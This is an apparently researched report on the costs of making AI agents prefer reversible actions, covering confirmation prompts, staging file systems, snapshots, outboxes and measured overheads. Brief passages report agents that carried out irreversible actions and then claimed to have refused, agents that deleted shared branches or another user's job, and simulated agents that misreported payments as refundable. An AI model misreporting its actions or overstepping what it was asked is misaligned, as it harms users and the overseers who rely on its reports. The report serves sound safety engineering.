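# What it costs to make AI agents prefer reversible actions

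## What it means for an agent to prefer reversible actions, and where the costs arise

An AI agent is a system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to act on other software as well as answer questions. People use agents to write code, sort email, update customer records and book travel. Some of these actions are easy to undo and some are impossible. The people who build or run an agent can give it a reversibility-preferring policy, which is a rule or disposition that makes it choose, stage or seek approval for actions according to how hard they are to undo.

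Preferring reversible actions prevents some accidents, but it also slows the agent down, uses storage, causes missed opportunities and interrupts people at their work. Anyone deciding whether to adopt such a policy needs to estimate how large these drawbacks are and whether they will eventually lead deployers (the people or organisations that run agents and set their permissions) to turn it off.

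### Agents and tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a short structured request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and supplies the details. For example, a call might name a mailbox search tool and give a sender's name and a range of dates. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and returns the result as text. The model reads the result and writes either another call or its final answer. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes this cycle as planning, acting, observing and planning again, and notes that it can run for hours on a long task.

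Every call passes through that ordinary software before it has any effect, so a deployer can hold it back or show it to a person first. A deployer can also count calls, which makes them a convenient unit for estimating a policy's costs.

### Why an action that no one can undo deserves more care

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts chatbots with agents: a reader can notice a chatbot's mistake and ignore the answer, but an agent's mistake is a change in the world that outlasts the conversation. An irreversible step early in a task also limits which corrections are possible later, and saying the right thing afterwards does not undo it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when they should not act, found that some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

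A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but, as Zhai and colleagues put it, a better planner cannot unsend a delivered email. They imagine a user who changes the request halfway through a task, and they work out how much work it then takes to deal with each earlier call. A call that only read data can be abandoned with no further work. A change with an exact inverse takes only the work of running that inverse, which is usually little. Some changes have no inverse but can be compensated for, and this takes work however capable the planner is. If an irreversible action conflicts with the new request, the agent can no longer satisfy that request in full. These results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they imply that a remedy has to come from better tools or from leaving irreversible steps until last.

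A reversible action is one whose effects someone can easily and fully undo, such as an edit to a file under version control (software that keeps every earlier version). A compensable action cannot be undone exactly, but someone can partly make up for it at some expense or effort, as with a booking that carries a cancellation fee. An irreversible action, such as sending an email or leaking a password, cannot be taken back by any later step. Researchers use finer scales and do not always agree on where the categories divide. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction, although the recipient has still read the first message.

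*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or agent responsible must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen the changed state or acted on it. A log of changes may meet only the first condition. Even with a complete backup, if a colleague edits a file after the agent does, restoring the old copy erases the colleague's work too, a problem Waghmare and Sufi reproduced in their file tests.

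The words "at small cost" matter just as much. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) gives the example of a shopping agent for which every step costs one unit, except returning a shipped item, which costs ten. Undoing the addition of an item to the cart costs one unit. Undoing an order, so that the item is back in the cart, costs three units if the shop has not yet shipped it (cancel, search, add) and twelve if it has. These totals assume that the item is still available to add again. If it keeps selling out, the agent has to keep searching, and the cost has no upper limit. Both actions would count as undoable under a yes-or-no test, but Canonaco and colleagues would let the agent fill the cart freely and have it ask a person before placing the order.

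Economists worked out the general case for preferring reversible actions in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered projects that permanently destroy something, such as Henry's example of a ring road through public forests around Paris. A planner who leaves the forest standing can still build next year, and keeping that choice open is valuable if the planner will know more by then about what the forest is worth. Economists call this quasi-option value, and a planner who ignores it by relying only on today's average estimates will build too often. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision-maker learns nothing by waiting. Agents can often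 learn something useful within minutes, when a test finishes or the user reads the draft and spots a wrong name. If nobody will review the postponed action and no new information is coming, waiting delays the work without any benefit.

### Four cautious responses and their costs

A model's developer can train it to prefer reversible actions, or the surrounding software can enforce that preference with a rule that intercepts calls. Either way, the preference can lead the agent to do four things when an action is hard to undo.

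An agent can replace an irreversible action with one that can be undone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them to favour easily reversible approaches where possible. In one example, a user wants old promotional emails deleted, and the recommended response is to offer to archive them instead, so that the user can recover any that turn out to matter. The cost is a slightly worse result, because archived messages still take up storage and a user who wanted them deleted for privacy has not got what they asked for.

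An agent can stage a change, which means holding it apart from the real system until someone or something releases or discards it. By default, a tool call's effect is live once the call finishes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer of software between agent and tools that holds back the effects it can, such as writes to local files. In the paper's travel example, three copies of an agent pursue different itineraries at once, and the layer keeps their file changes private until one itinerary is chosen. The agent has to place a booking to find out whether the price and the seat are real, so the layer lets bookings through and tries to cancel those for the rejected itineraries. Staging takes machine time and storage, including for changes that are later discarded. A related technique, the snapshot (a saved state to which a system can return), needs similar resources.

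The third response is to wait, which can mean losing some or all of an action's benefits. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* distinguishes between benefits that shrink gradually as an action is put off, which is common, and opportunities that disappear altogether, which happens sometimes. One agent's delay can also hold up another. Under the rules that Mohammadi and colleagues chose, an agent whose changes affect the same resource as an earlier agent's cannot finalise them until the earlier agent is done. If the earlier agent hangs, the later one is stuck until a timeout frees it. Mohammadi and colleagues openly accept these stalls in exchange for consistency. Waiting is also not always the reversible choice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, uses climate policy as an example, since postponing action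 avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. An agent that delays a security fix while attackers are active faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

Finally, the agent can issue a confirmation request, a prompt that stops it until a person approves or refuses the action. This takes human attention, which usually costs more per minute than anything else the agent uses. OpenAI acknowledges in the *Model Spec* that confirming every step would often be impractical, and warns that prompts about trivial matters could train users to approve everything without thinking, a form of approval fatigue. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly lists checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks as a fault, alongside needless refusals.

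### The accounting

The costs go into a single sum:

**net value of the policy = harm avoided − overhead − delay losses − attention costs**

Overhead covers machine time, storage and whatever the user loses by getting a poorer substitute. Delay losses are the benefits lost when an action happens late or the policy blocks it. Attention costs are the time people spend reading and deciding on confirmation requests. All the terms are expected values over the same period, in the same currency.

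A reviewer's response can contribute to more than one cost term, so it is easy to double count. Suppose a reviewer takes an hour to notice a request and a minute to answer it. The minute is an attention cost, and the hour is a delay loss only to the extent that something was lost by waiting. If the agent did other work in the meantime and nothing was urgent, the delay loss may be close to zero.

When an agent holds back, the value of the work it doesn't do counts as a loss. Anthropic instructs Claude never to regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and *AgentAbstain* counts both holding back too much and acting too readily as errors. An agent that refused every outward action would avoid all the harm such actions can do, but it would still leave its deployer worse off if most of them were useful.

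Every term in the sum is also a difference between two policies. Harm avoided is the expected harm under an alternative policy minus the expected harm under the policy in question. Each cost is the policy's cost minus the alternative's, so it has no definite size unless the alternative is named. The OECD chapter makes much the same point about quasi-option value, judging its size by whether the chance to wait changes the decision people would otherwise have made.

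The number of interruptions a rule adds can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Waghmare and Sufi took 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack and counted the points at which various rules would have stopped the agent for approval. Their own rule, which becomes stricter about outward calls once the agent has read data, would have stopped it 1,904 times, all of which are added interruptions when the comparison is an agent that never asks. A cruder rule that asks only about the most severe actions would have stopped the agent 1,087 times, so their rule adds 817 interruptions to that. A simple rule that lets the agent read freely and asks before it writes would have stopped it 1,895 times, so their rule adds nine.

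The choice of rule affects the benefit as well as the cost. In a separate set of 29 runs where an attack had succeeded, Waghmare and Sufi's rule would have stopped the harmful action in all 29, the read/write rule in 18 and the severity rule in nine. Waghmare and Sufi's rule outperforms the read/write rule only because it treats visits to web pages as possible leaks rather than ordinary reading. These results come from replaying old recordings of a single model, with no real person answering the prompts. They are good evidence about how often rules of this kind would interrupt an agent on these tasks, but weaker evidence about how much harm the interruptions would prevent.

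### An invented example: one team's agent

Take an invented team whose agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day. Staff time costs $90 an hour, or $1.50 a minute.

| What the call does | Calls per day | Can the team undo it? | Unwanted calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only reads (opens a file, searches records) | 600 | Nothing to undo | – |
| Changes local files | 360 | Yes, at small cost | – |
| Reaches outside (emails a customer, makes a booking) | 40 | Not fully | 2 |

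The two unwanted calls might be an email to the wrong customer and a booking for the wrong week. The example leaves out mistakes in the 360 file changes because the team can easily reverse them. It also doesn't estimate the harm from an unwanted outward call. Much depends on that harm, which could range from a minute's embarrassment to the damage from a leaked password.

Forty calls in 1,000 is high compared with the best real figure. Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, which would be eight a day here. The gap is partly because the 40 include compensable actions such as bookings, and partly because the agents do different work. Nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where long runs of file edits add to the total. A team that deals with customers all day would presumably send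 a larger share of its calls outside the company.

Now suppose the team has the agent ask before each of the 40 outward calls, and that each request takes a minute to answer, a placeholder figure. If the agent previously ran in bypass mode, where it acts without asking for confirmation, the new policy takes 40 minutes of attention a day, which costs $60, and gives a reviewer the chance to stop two unwanted actions. If the agent previously asked before every call that changed anything, it was making 400 requests a day. The new policy eliminates 360 of them, saving $540 a day, and the reviewer still sees both unwanted calls, which are easier to spot among 40 requests than among 400.

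## Counting the actions the policy affects

The invented team's bill depended mostly on how many calls needed a person's approval. Approvals cost $60 at 40 requests a day and $600 at 400. To find that number for a real agent, a deployer has to sort its calls by how hard they are to undo and count the ones that need approval, and both steps are easy to get wrong.

### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes, according to what it would take to put the outside world back as it was.

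| Class | What undoing it takes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing | Reading a file, querying a database |
| Reversible | Another call that restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, setting a flag |
| Compensable | A further call that leads to an acceptable state, though not the original one | Emailing someone (send a correction), booking a ticket (cancel for a fee) |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it would cost far too much | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data |

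They call the "no change" class "idempotent", which can mislead because programmers normally use that word for a call that has the same effect whether it runs once or twice. Switching a flag on fits that description, but it changes the flag's state and belongs in the reversible class.

Waghmare and Sufi add a class between compensable and irreversible, for actions that only another person or an outside process can put right. They include changes to passwords and access rights in this class. It helps deployers whose agents do a lot of administrative work, because a change that an administrator could reverse in an afternoon is neither easy to undo nor permanent.

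When a user changes a request halfway through a task, the cost of dealing with earlier calls rises from one class of action to the next, and an irreversible action can make the new request impossible to fulfil. Zhai and colleagues call this the Irreversibility Cost Principle. It applies only to actions that conflict with the new request. A hotel booking for the right week needs no correction if the user changes the dinner menu. The number of compensable and irreversible calls therefore measures the deployer's exposure, and the eventual cost also depends on how many of those calls turn out to be wrong.

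The number of undoing or compensating calls also depends on how the agent recovers. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, a simulated user contradicted the first compensable action the agent took. An agent that went back only as far as the conflicting action averaged 0.78 of these calls per run. One that undid everything and started again averaged 3.44, and its results scored about the same (3.17 out of 5, against 3.07).

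### Why the count should use calls, not tools

Zhai and colleagues also give a formula for the number of actions that carry an unavoidable cost. If ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the share of actions that change nothing or are reversible, then a run of *n* actions should contain, on average, at least

**(1 − ρ) · n**

actions that are compensable or irreversible. With ρ at 0.96 and 1,000 actions, that is 40.

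They measure ρ as the share of *tools* available to the agent, which a deployer can work out before the agent has done anything. But agents use some tools far more than others. Suppose the invented team's agent has ten tools, three of which reach outside the company. Then ρ is 0.7, and the formula predicts at least 300 outward calls a day when the real number is 40.

The formula also fails on the paper's own test scenarios. In the longest, which has 15 planned steps, the first compensable action comes at step nine, so at most seven steps can be compensable or irreversible. At the lowest value of ρ tested, 0.25, the formula gives a minimum of more than 11. The formula works as a lower bound only if the agent picks its tools evenly or favours hard-to-undo ones. If ρ is the share of *calls* instead, the formula gives the exact number of such calls, but someone has to read the logs to find ρ.

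Counting an agent's tools can greatly overstate how many of its actions the policy affects. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools and put 32% of them in the compensable class or worse, including 21.5% that they labelled irreversible. In Anthropic's sample of customer traffic, only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. The two studies cover different tools, so their figures can't be compared precisely, but the gap still suggests that a list of what the agent could do is a poor basis for estimating a day's approvals.

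### Which effects can wait

Whether someone can undo an effect is separate from whether software can delay it. Mohammadi and colleagues, who built the Atomix layer described earlier, call an effect "bufferable" if the software can delay it until the task is settled, as with most writes to local files. They call it "externalized" if it must happen as soon as the call runs, as with a request to another company's system.

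Not everything on the agent's own machine can wait. Mohammadi and colleagues count deleting a file or printing a page as externalized, since both are permanent once done. By contrast, a hotel reservation with free cancellation happens at once on someone else's system, but the agent can cancel it.

A deployer needs both labels because they point to different precautions. The hypothetical team can stage nearly all of its 360 daily file changes. It can't stage the 40 outward calls in the same way, so it has to either let them run and repair any damage afterward, or have someone decide beforehand whether to run them.

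### Shares measured in agent traffic

The 0.8% figure from Anthropic is the best available for agents in actual use, though it is a narrow measure. Claude judged each call from the instructions and conversation before it, and the example of an irreversible action was an email to a customer. Anthropic could not follow a whole session, or tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026, and the mix of work customers give agents may have changed since.

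Even if only a small share of calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of containing at least one. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many runs have none and some have several.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, give much higher figures. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026), a separate paper by Atomix's lead author, analysed 38,452 runs from two benchmarks, one of customer service and one of agents under attack from planted instructions. External effects made up 22% of the calls. The analysis identified them with a fixed word list that included "pay", "refund" and "send" but also "update" and "create", so it must have counted many changes that are easy to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi's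 replay, which used one of the same benchmarks and a close relative of the other, gives a similar result. Asking before every write would have stopped 1,895 of the 8,761 calls (21.6%) in the runs without an attack.

Mohammadi also found that these effects tended to come late in a run, and that which effect occurred depended largely on the task, regardless of the agent. Sampling only the first calls of each run will therefore undercount the effects. A deployer also cannot safely use a figure from an agent that does different work.

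Coding agents differ widely in the share of their calls that fall into the wider category of state-changing calls. *EPISTEME* (2026), which required agents to declare the purpose of each call, reported that 30% of calls changed something across 400 runs. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on programming the rules of games, found that Claude Opus 5 used 42.9% of its calls to modify things, while GPT-5.6 Sol used 14.6%. Under a policy that requires agents to ask about every change, switching models could therefore more than double the number of requests, even on the same tasks.

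By these standards, the invented team's agent changes things fairly often, in 40% of its calls. Outward calls make up 4% of its calls, which is between Anthropic's figure and the benchmarks'.

### Why actions end up in the wrong class

All these figures depend on sorting the calls correctly. The easiest method is to sort by tool name, but that leaves a large share of real calls unsorted. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost two million tool calls from programmers who agreed to share their sessions. Tools for reading and searching accounted for about 23% of the calls, and tools for editing and writing files for about 16%. More than 45% were shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system and can do almost anything. One of the study's categories, file commands, includes both `ls`, which lists a folder's contents, and `rm`, which deletes files.

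Knowing the command isn't always enough either, because its effect depends on its target. Programmers often run `rm -rf node_modules`, which deletes a folder of code they can download again. The same command run on the top of the file system tries to delete everything on the machine. *CARE* (2026), a system for checking commands before they run, starts with a list of about 250 commands and their usual risks. It then applies extra rules to commands with more than one use, such as `find`, which normally searches for files but can also run another program on whatever it finds.

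Sometimes a person can't classify a command without knowing who owns its target, which the command doesn't show. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code project. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, the user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

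It is even harder to tell what a command will do when it runs a script. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gives the example of `python script.py`, which may be safe or unsafe depending on what the file contains. Its automated checker can open the file to find out. Anthropic likewise instructs its checker to judge a file's contents when an agent writes the file and then runs it.

The agent's own description of a call is a weak substitute. In *EPISTEME*, agents declared 96.3% of their shell commands read-only. That may well be accurate, since they mostly edited code with other tools, but a policy that trusted the label would let a mislabelled command run without requesting approval. Toolmakers' labels have similar problems. Many tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, carry hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and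 Sufi compared the hints for 481 tools with their own draft labels. For 20 tools, the hints implied that no approval was necessary but the draft labels required it, and for 41 the reverse was true.

A correct label can become wrong when circumstances change. Waghmare and Sufi tested the usual command for undoing a commit (a saved version) in the version-control program Git. It normally worked, but when a colleague had committed something after the agent, it removed the colleague's commit from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. No single label is always right for closing a browser tab, either. When they closed tabs containing unsaved drafts and reopened them, text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

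### How far judges disagree

If the facts are this hard to establish, people who sort the same actions will often reach different answers. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, measured disagreement on 125 actions by coding agents, deliberately including many ambiguous or disguised ones. Three raters marked each action as safe, in need of approval, or one to block. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52. This statistic compares how often raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

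**kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that a pair of raters agreed on about 68% of actions.

Turan had a language model play all three raters: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. The roles called for different attitudes to risk, so some of the disagreement was built in. But raters based on language models may also share blind spots that a group of people would not. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often human reviewers would agree. It also concerns whether an action should go ahead, which is a broader judgement than whether anyone could undo it.

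The individual results are more useful for estimating how much human attention the policy would require. The pragmatic rater marked 87 of the 125 actions as safe, and the cautious rater marked 45. If the agent asked a person about all the others, it would make 38 requests under the pragmatic rater's labels and 80 under the cautious rater's. The choice of rater could therefore more than double the number of requests, even with the same set of actions.

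Waghmare and Sufi found a similar lean towards caution when one of them reviewed a sample of their draft labels with an AI assistant. Of 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft had called exactly restorable, but the reviewer put only two tools in that class. Much of the difference came from assumptions about whether an outsider might have seen the change and who could reverse it. There was only one reviewer, who approved most of the ratings in batches, so we can't tell from the match rate which set of labels is better. The disagreement suggests that a deployer should write down those assumptions before anyone starts labelling tools.

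### Base rates in the running example

A base rate is how common something is in a group, here the share of unwanted actions among the calls a person has to review. The invented agent makes two unwanted outward calls a day. If it asks about all 400 calls that change anything, the base rate is 0.5%, and the reviewer sees 398 harmless requests along with the two unwanted ones. If it asks only about the 40 outward calls, the base rate rises to 5%, and the reviewer sees only 38 harmless requests.

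Those figures assume that every call is sorted correctly. Suppose instead that the agent writes and runs a short script that emails the wrong customer. The call looks like a script running on the local machine, so it is sorted with the reversible changes. The agent now asks before making 39 calls, which include only one of the two unwanted actions. Now suppose an error in the other direction, where the sorting is otherwise correct but treats 36 of the 360 local file changes, or one in ten, as outward calls.

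| What the agent asks about | Requests a day | Unwanted actions among them | Harmless requests per unwanted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call that changes something | 400 | 2 | 199 |
| Outward calls, all sorted correctly | 40 | 2 | 19 |
| Outward calls, with the unwanted email misfiled | 39 | 1 | 38 |
| Outward calls, plus 36 misfiled file changes | 76 | 2 | 37 |

The two sorting errors produce almost the same ratio but do very different damage. Misfiling 36 harmless changes takes an extra 36 minutes of staff time, or $54 a day, and the reviewer will soon notice and complain. Misfiling the email saves $1.50, but it means that even a perfect reviewer can stop only half of the unwanted actions, and this can't be detected from the number of requests.

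Mohammadi found the same imbalance in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents that shared a limit on unrecoverable losses. The software charged each purchase against the limit in advance. When it charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs without the software detecting it. When it charged four times the correct amount, the agents could complete only 5% of their proposed purchases by value, which any operator would notice. In another test, dishonest agents reported final payments as refundable, and losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs.

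This is a good reason to treat unfamiliar actions as hard to undo, but existing systems differ. Waghmare and Sufi's software treats a tool it has no information about as irreversible. *CARE* gives an unknown command a risk score of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below the score for downloading a file. The stricter default will produce more requests, especially in the first weeks, when the sorting rules don't yet cover the agent's most common commands.

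Random checks can take weeks to find a misfiled action. The team now classes 361 calls a day as reversible, and one of them is misfiled. If that mistake happened daily, a colleague who checked 20 of the calls at random each day would find it about once every 18 days. Even if 300 checks found no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or three to four misfiled calls a day. The team would do better to check scripts and unfamiliar shell commands first, since it is hardest to tell from their text what they do.

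## Measuring the overhead of staging, snapshots and undo

Staging the hypothetical team's 360 daily file changes and handling its 40 outward calls both take computing time and storage, and both require software to be built. Researchers have timed several such systems on very different workloads, so one system's percentage overhead is hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was doing.

### From staged change to commit

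*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system for coding agents that the team built after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files. It sits between the agent and the real disk. Commands read the original file until one opens it for writing. YoloFS then copies the file into a separate store and uses the copy from then on. If the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original in place.

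After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted. An agent that spots a mistake in the list can return to the previous snapshot. At the end of the session, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the real disk or aborts, which discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

The list of effects is useful because a command's text may not reveal what it does. Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, including one where a code formatter also deleted documentation. In the other three, the agent accepted the changes. For example, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and took this for normal behaviour. Those changes were still staged, so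 a user could have rejected them. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, which made damage easier to spot than in a large project.

Another approach lets commands change the real files but keeps a copy of the earlier state. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a system that runs harmless commands immediately, blocks known destructive ones and copies the whole workspace before running anything else. The system restores the copy if the command reports failure and deletes it if the command reports success. This works well for an installation that fails halfway. But a command that deletes the wrong folder normally reports success, so the system deletes the copy before anyone notices the mistake.

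### Full copies and copy-on-write

Yan timed the installation of a Python package in a project folder of about 250 MB. It took 4.69 seconds without protection and 6.51 seconds with it, an increase of 39%. Copying the folder accounted for most of the extra time. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, which doesn't match these times.

Neither percentage would apply to other commands, because the copying time depends on the size of the folder, not on the command. A small edit that takes a hundredth of a second would also need about 1.8 seconds of copying. If the folder were ten times larger, every change would probably take about 18 extra seconds. A deployer should therefore estimate the overhead of full copying in seconds per change.

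Copy-on-write avoids most of this work. The old and new versions share unchanged data, and the system copies only what the agent alters. Systems differ in how much they copy at a time. YoloFS copies a whole file when the agent first opens it for writing, so changing one line of a 1 GB log means copying 1 GB. DeltaBox (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026), designed for agents that often backtrack, can copy just the 4 KB blocks that change.

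Agents usually change very little at each step, so a full copy would mostly duplicate unchanged data. When Dong and colleagues recorded agents fixing software bugs, an average step changed about 0.005% of the stored files by size and 12.2% of the memory in use.

### The cost over a whole coding task

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on tasks adapted from real changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The tasks involved building the kernel, then repeatedly searching, editing and rebuilding it. YoloFS took the same time as the ordinary Linux file system, except for an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. In a separate test on a 1 GB file, its reading and writing speeds were within about 2% of normal.

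Another research system, BranchFS, did much worse on the same work. It added more than two minutes to a 20-second build, and then a bug stopped it from continuing. Its designers' measurements look far better. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that BranchFS creates an isolated working copy in under 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) and commits small changes in under a millisecond.

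Both sets of measurements can be right. Wang and Zheng timed the start and end of a working copy, but a build reads and writes many files in between. BranchFS runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel, so the operating system has to pass each file operation to it and wait for a response. Zhong and colleagues found that this cut writing speed by about 85% and made operations such as listing and renaming files more than 20 times slower. BranchFS is an early prototype and they were promoting a rival system, which limits the comparison, but it still shows why a deployer should time a typical task from start to finish.

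BranchFS also makes the original files read-only while any working copy exists. This prevents conflicting edits, but a colleague can't change those files until the agent has finished, a delay that timing tests wouldn't record.

Staging can save some human attention, because the agent no longer needs permission for each file change. Zhong and colleagues gave agents 112 routine single-operation tasks, such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code needed an average of 0.9 user interactions per task on its own and 0.4 with YoloFS. Most of the reduction came from work inside the project folder, where the average fell from 0.8 to zero, while for files outside the project it fell only from 1.1 to 0.9.

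The 0.4 figure counts permission requests during the task but not the review at the end, which also takes someone's time. OpenAI's coding agent Codex also averaged 0.4 without staging, by trying each command in a restricted environment first and asking only if the restrictions blocked it. This took more tool calls, 1.8 per task compared with 1.1 for Claude Code with YoloFS.

### Going back when programs are running

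Restoring only an agent's files can leave a running program using contents that are no longer on the disk. DeltaBox therefore saves files and memory together. When the agent finishes a step, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes, starts a new layer on top and makes a frozen copy of the running process. It does this while the agent is waiting for the language model's next output.

Dong and colleagues replayed runs in which agents tried several ways of fixing a bug and backtracked when one failed. An average run had 26 saves and 28 returns to an earlier state. They compared DeltaBox with several alternatives, including two products that save the state of an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer).

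| Method | Time to save | Time to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files, then rerun earlier commands | 313 ms, once per run | 14.2 s |
| CubeSandbox (whole virtual machine) | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B (whole virtual machine) | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

DeltaBox finished its saves during the model's thinking time, so the agent never had to wait. Restoring an earlier state took 9.29 milliseconds if DeltaBox had already discarded the frozen process and had to rebuild it from a saved image. Over whole runs, DeltaBox added 1–2% to the time that the model and its actions took, while E2B added 64–86% and CubeSandbox 74–104%.

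Those totals come from agents that backtracked about as often as they saved. Most agents in ordinary use probably backtrack much less, but every save would still add overhead, and saves made up 71% of E2B's total overhead. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that also records only changes. It added 1–3% to the time agents took to administer computers and databases.

Deciding when to go back also takes time. In *MyAG*, Zhang (2026) measured a web agent that could return to an earlier state, and the model calls for that decision took 4.8% of its total time. A browser's "go back" action averaged 2.41 seconds, over a thousand times longer than a DeltaBox rollback. If an agent works mainly on websites, faster snapshots on its own machine will make little difference.

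### Outboxes and compensating actions

None of these snapshots can unsend an email. Yan acknowledges that restoring files does not undo a request already sent to another company's system, and DeltaBox restores only what is inside its own environment. Restoring only the local part of a task can also create a new problem. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that updates a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. If someone then restores only the local files, the report no longer matches the database.

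One solution is an outbox, which holds outgoing messages until the system has checked them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines an outbox with staging for local files. Each outbox entry records the message's destination, its contents, the earlier results it draws on and whether it is allowed to be sent. Before sending anything, Cordon checks the task's file changes and messages together, so it can catch a chat message that summarises a log containing a password, even if reading the log and posting the message would each look harmless. If the check fails, Cordon cancels the messages and discards the file changes.

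An outbox also has to avoid sending the same message twice. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from errors, distinguishes between sending a request and the request taking effect. If the connection fails between the two, the agent may see an error even though the email has gone out, and send it again. Cordon gives each outbox entry a unique key to prevent this. After a crash, it won't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

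Mohammadi and colleagues measured this risk by deliberately causing errors in 600 runs with two emails each. With no protection, all 1,200 emails went out unchecked. When the system restored a snapshot and tried again after each error, 1,351 went out, because some retries sent duplicates. With their Atomix layer, none of the 1,200 went out without clearance.

An outbox suits emails because the agent can usually continue without a reply. A booking usually can't wait, so the system needs a compensating action ready, such as a cancellation.

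Guo and colleagues' software intercepts each change to a database, saves the old values of the affected rows, makes the change, and records which rows it touched. The database treats these steps as a unit, so either all of them happen or none do. To undo several changes, the software restores the old values in reverse order.

The software rejects any request it can't make undoable in this way, so the agent loses some potentially useful actions. It also depends on nobody else working on the same data. Otherwise, restoring the old values could erase someone else's update, as restoring an old file did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

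Compensation can also fail, for example because a cancellation deadline has passed. Atomix tries each compensation up to three times, then records the failure for a person to handle. A full estimate of the overhead should therefore include staff time for failed compensations.

### Why Cordon's faster runs are misleading

Chen and colleagues timed Cordon on 45 short workflows, each designed to include a risky action such as sending out information derived from a secret. Without protection, the agent carried out the risky action in all 45 workflows, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. They repeated the workflows with different settings for answering Cordon's approval requests.

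| Setting | Mean time per workflow | Model calls, all 45 workflows | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No staging | 25.55 s | 162 | 0 |
| Staging, approve | 31.35 s | 119 | 45 |
| Staging, reject | 23.64 s | 125 | 36 |
| Staging, mixed | 31.12 s | 127 | 40 |

When every request was approved, the mean time rose by 5.8 seconds, or about 23%. But when Chen and colleagues excluded the time spent waiting for approval, the staged runs took roughly 18 to 19 seconds and were 24.6–27.9% faster than the unprotected ones. Waiting therefore added about 12 to 13 seconds to each workflow in the approve setting. The settings fixed the answers in advance, so this figure isn't an estimate of how long a person would take to respond.

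The staged runs were faster mainly because Cordon cut short a risky sequence that the unprotected agent carried through to the end. They made 22–27% fewer model calls, and waiting for the model accounted for more than 60% of their running time. Harmless tasks contain no such sequence, so these results don't show that staging speeds up ordinary work.

Excluding the approval wait, Cordon's overhead was 22–23% of the running time, or a little over four seconds per workflow. An ordinary task that makes all its usual model calls would probably be slower by about that much. Some of the delay may come from Cordon copying the whole working folder before it runs a command, since it takes longer to start in a large folder. Chen and colleagues also ran two standard benchmarks of ordinary tasks and found that success rates hardly changed, but they don't give times for those runs.

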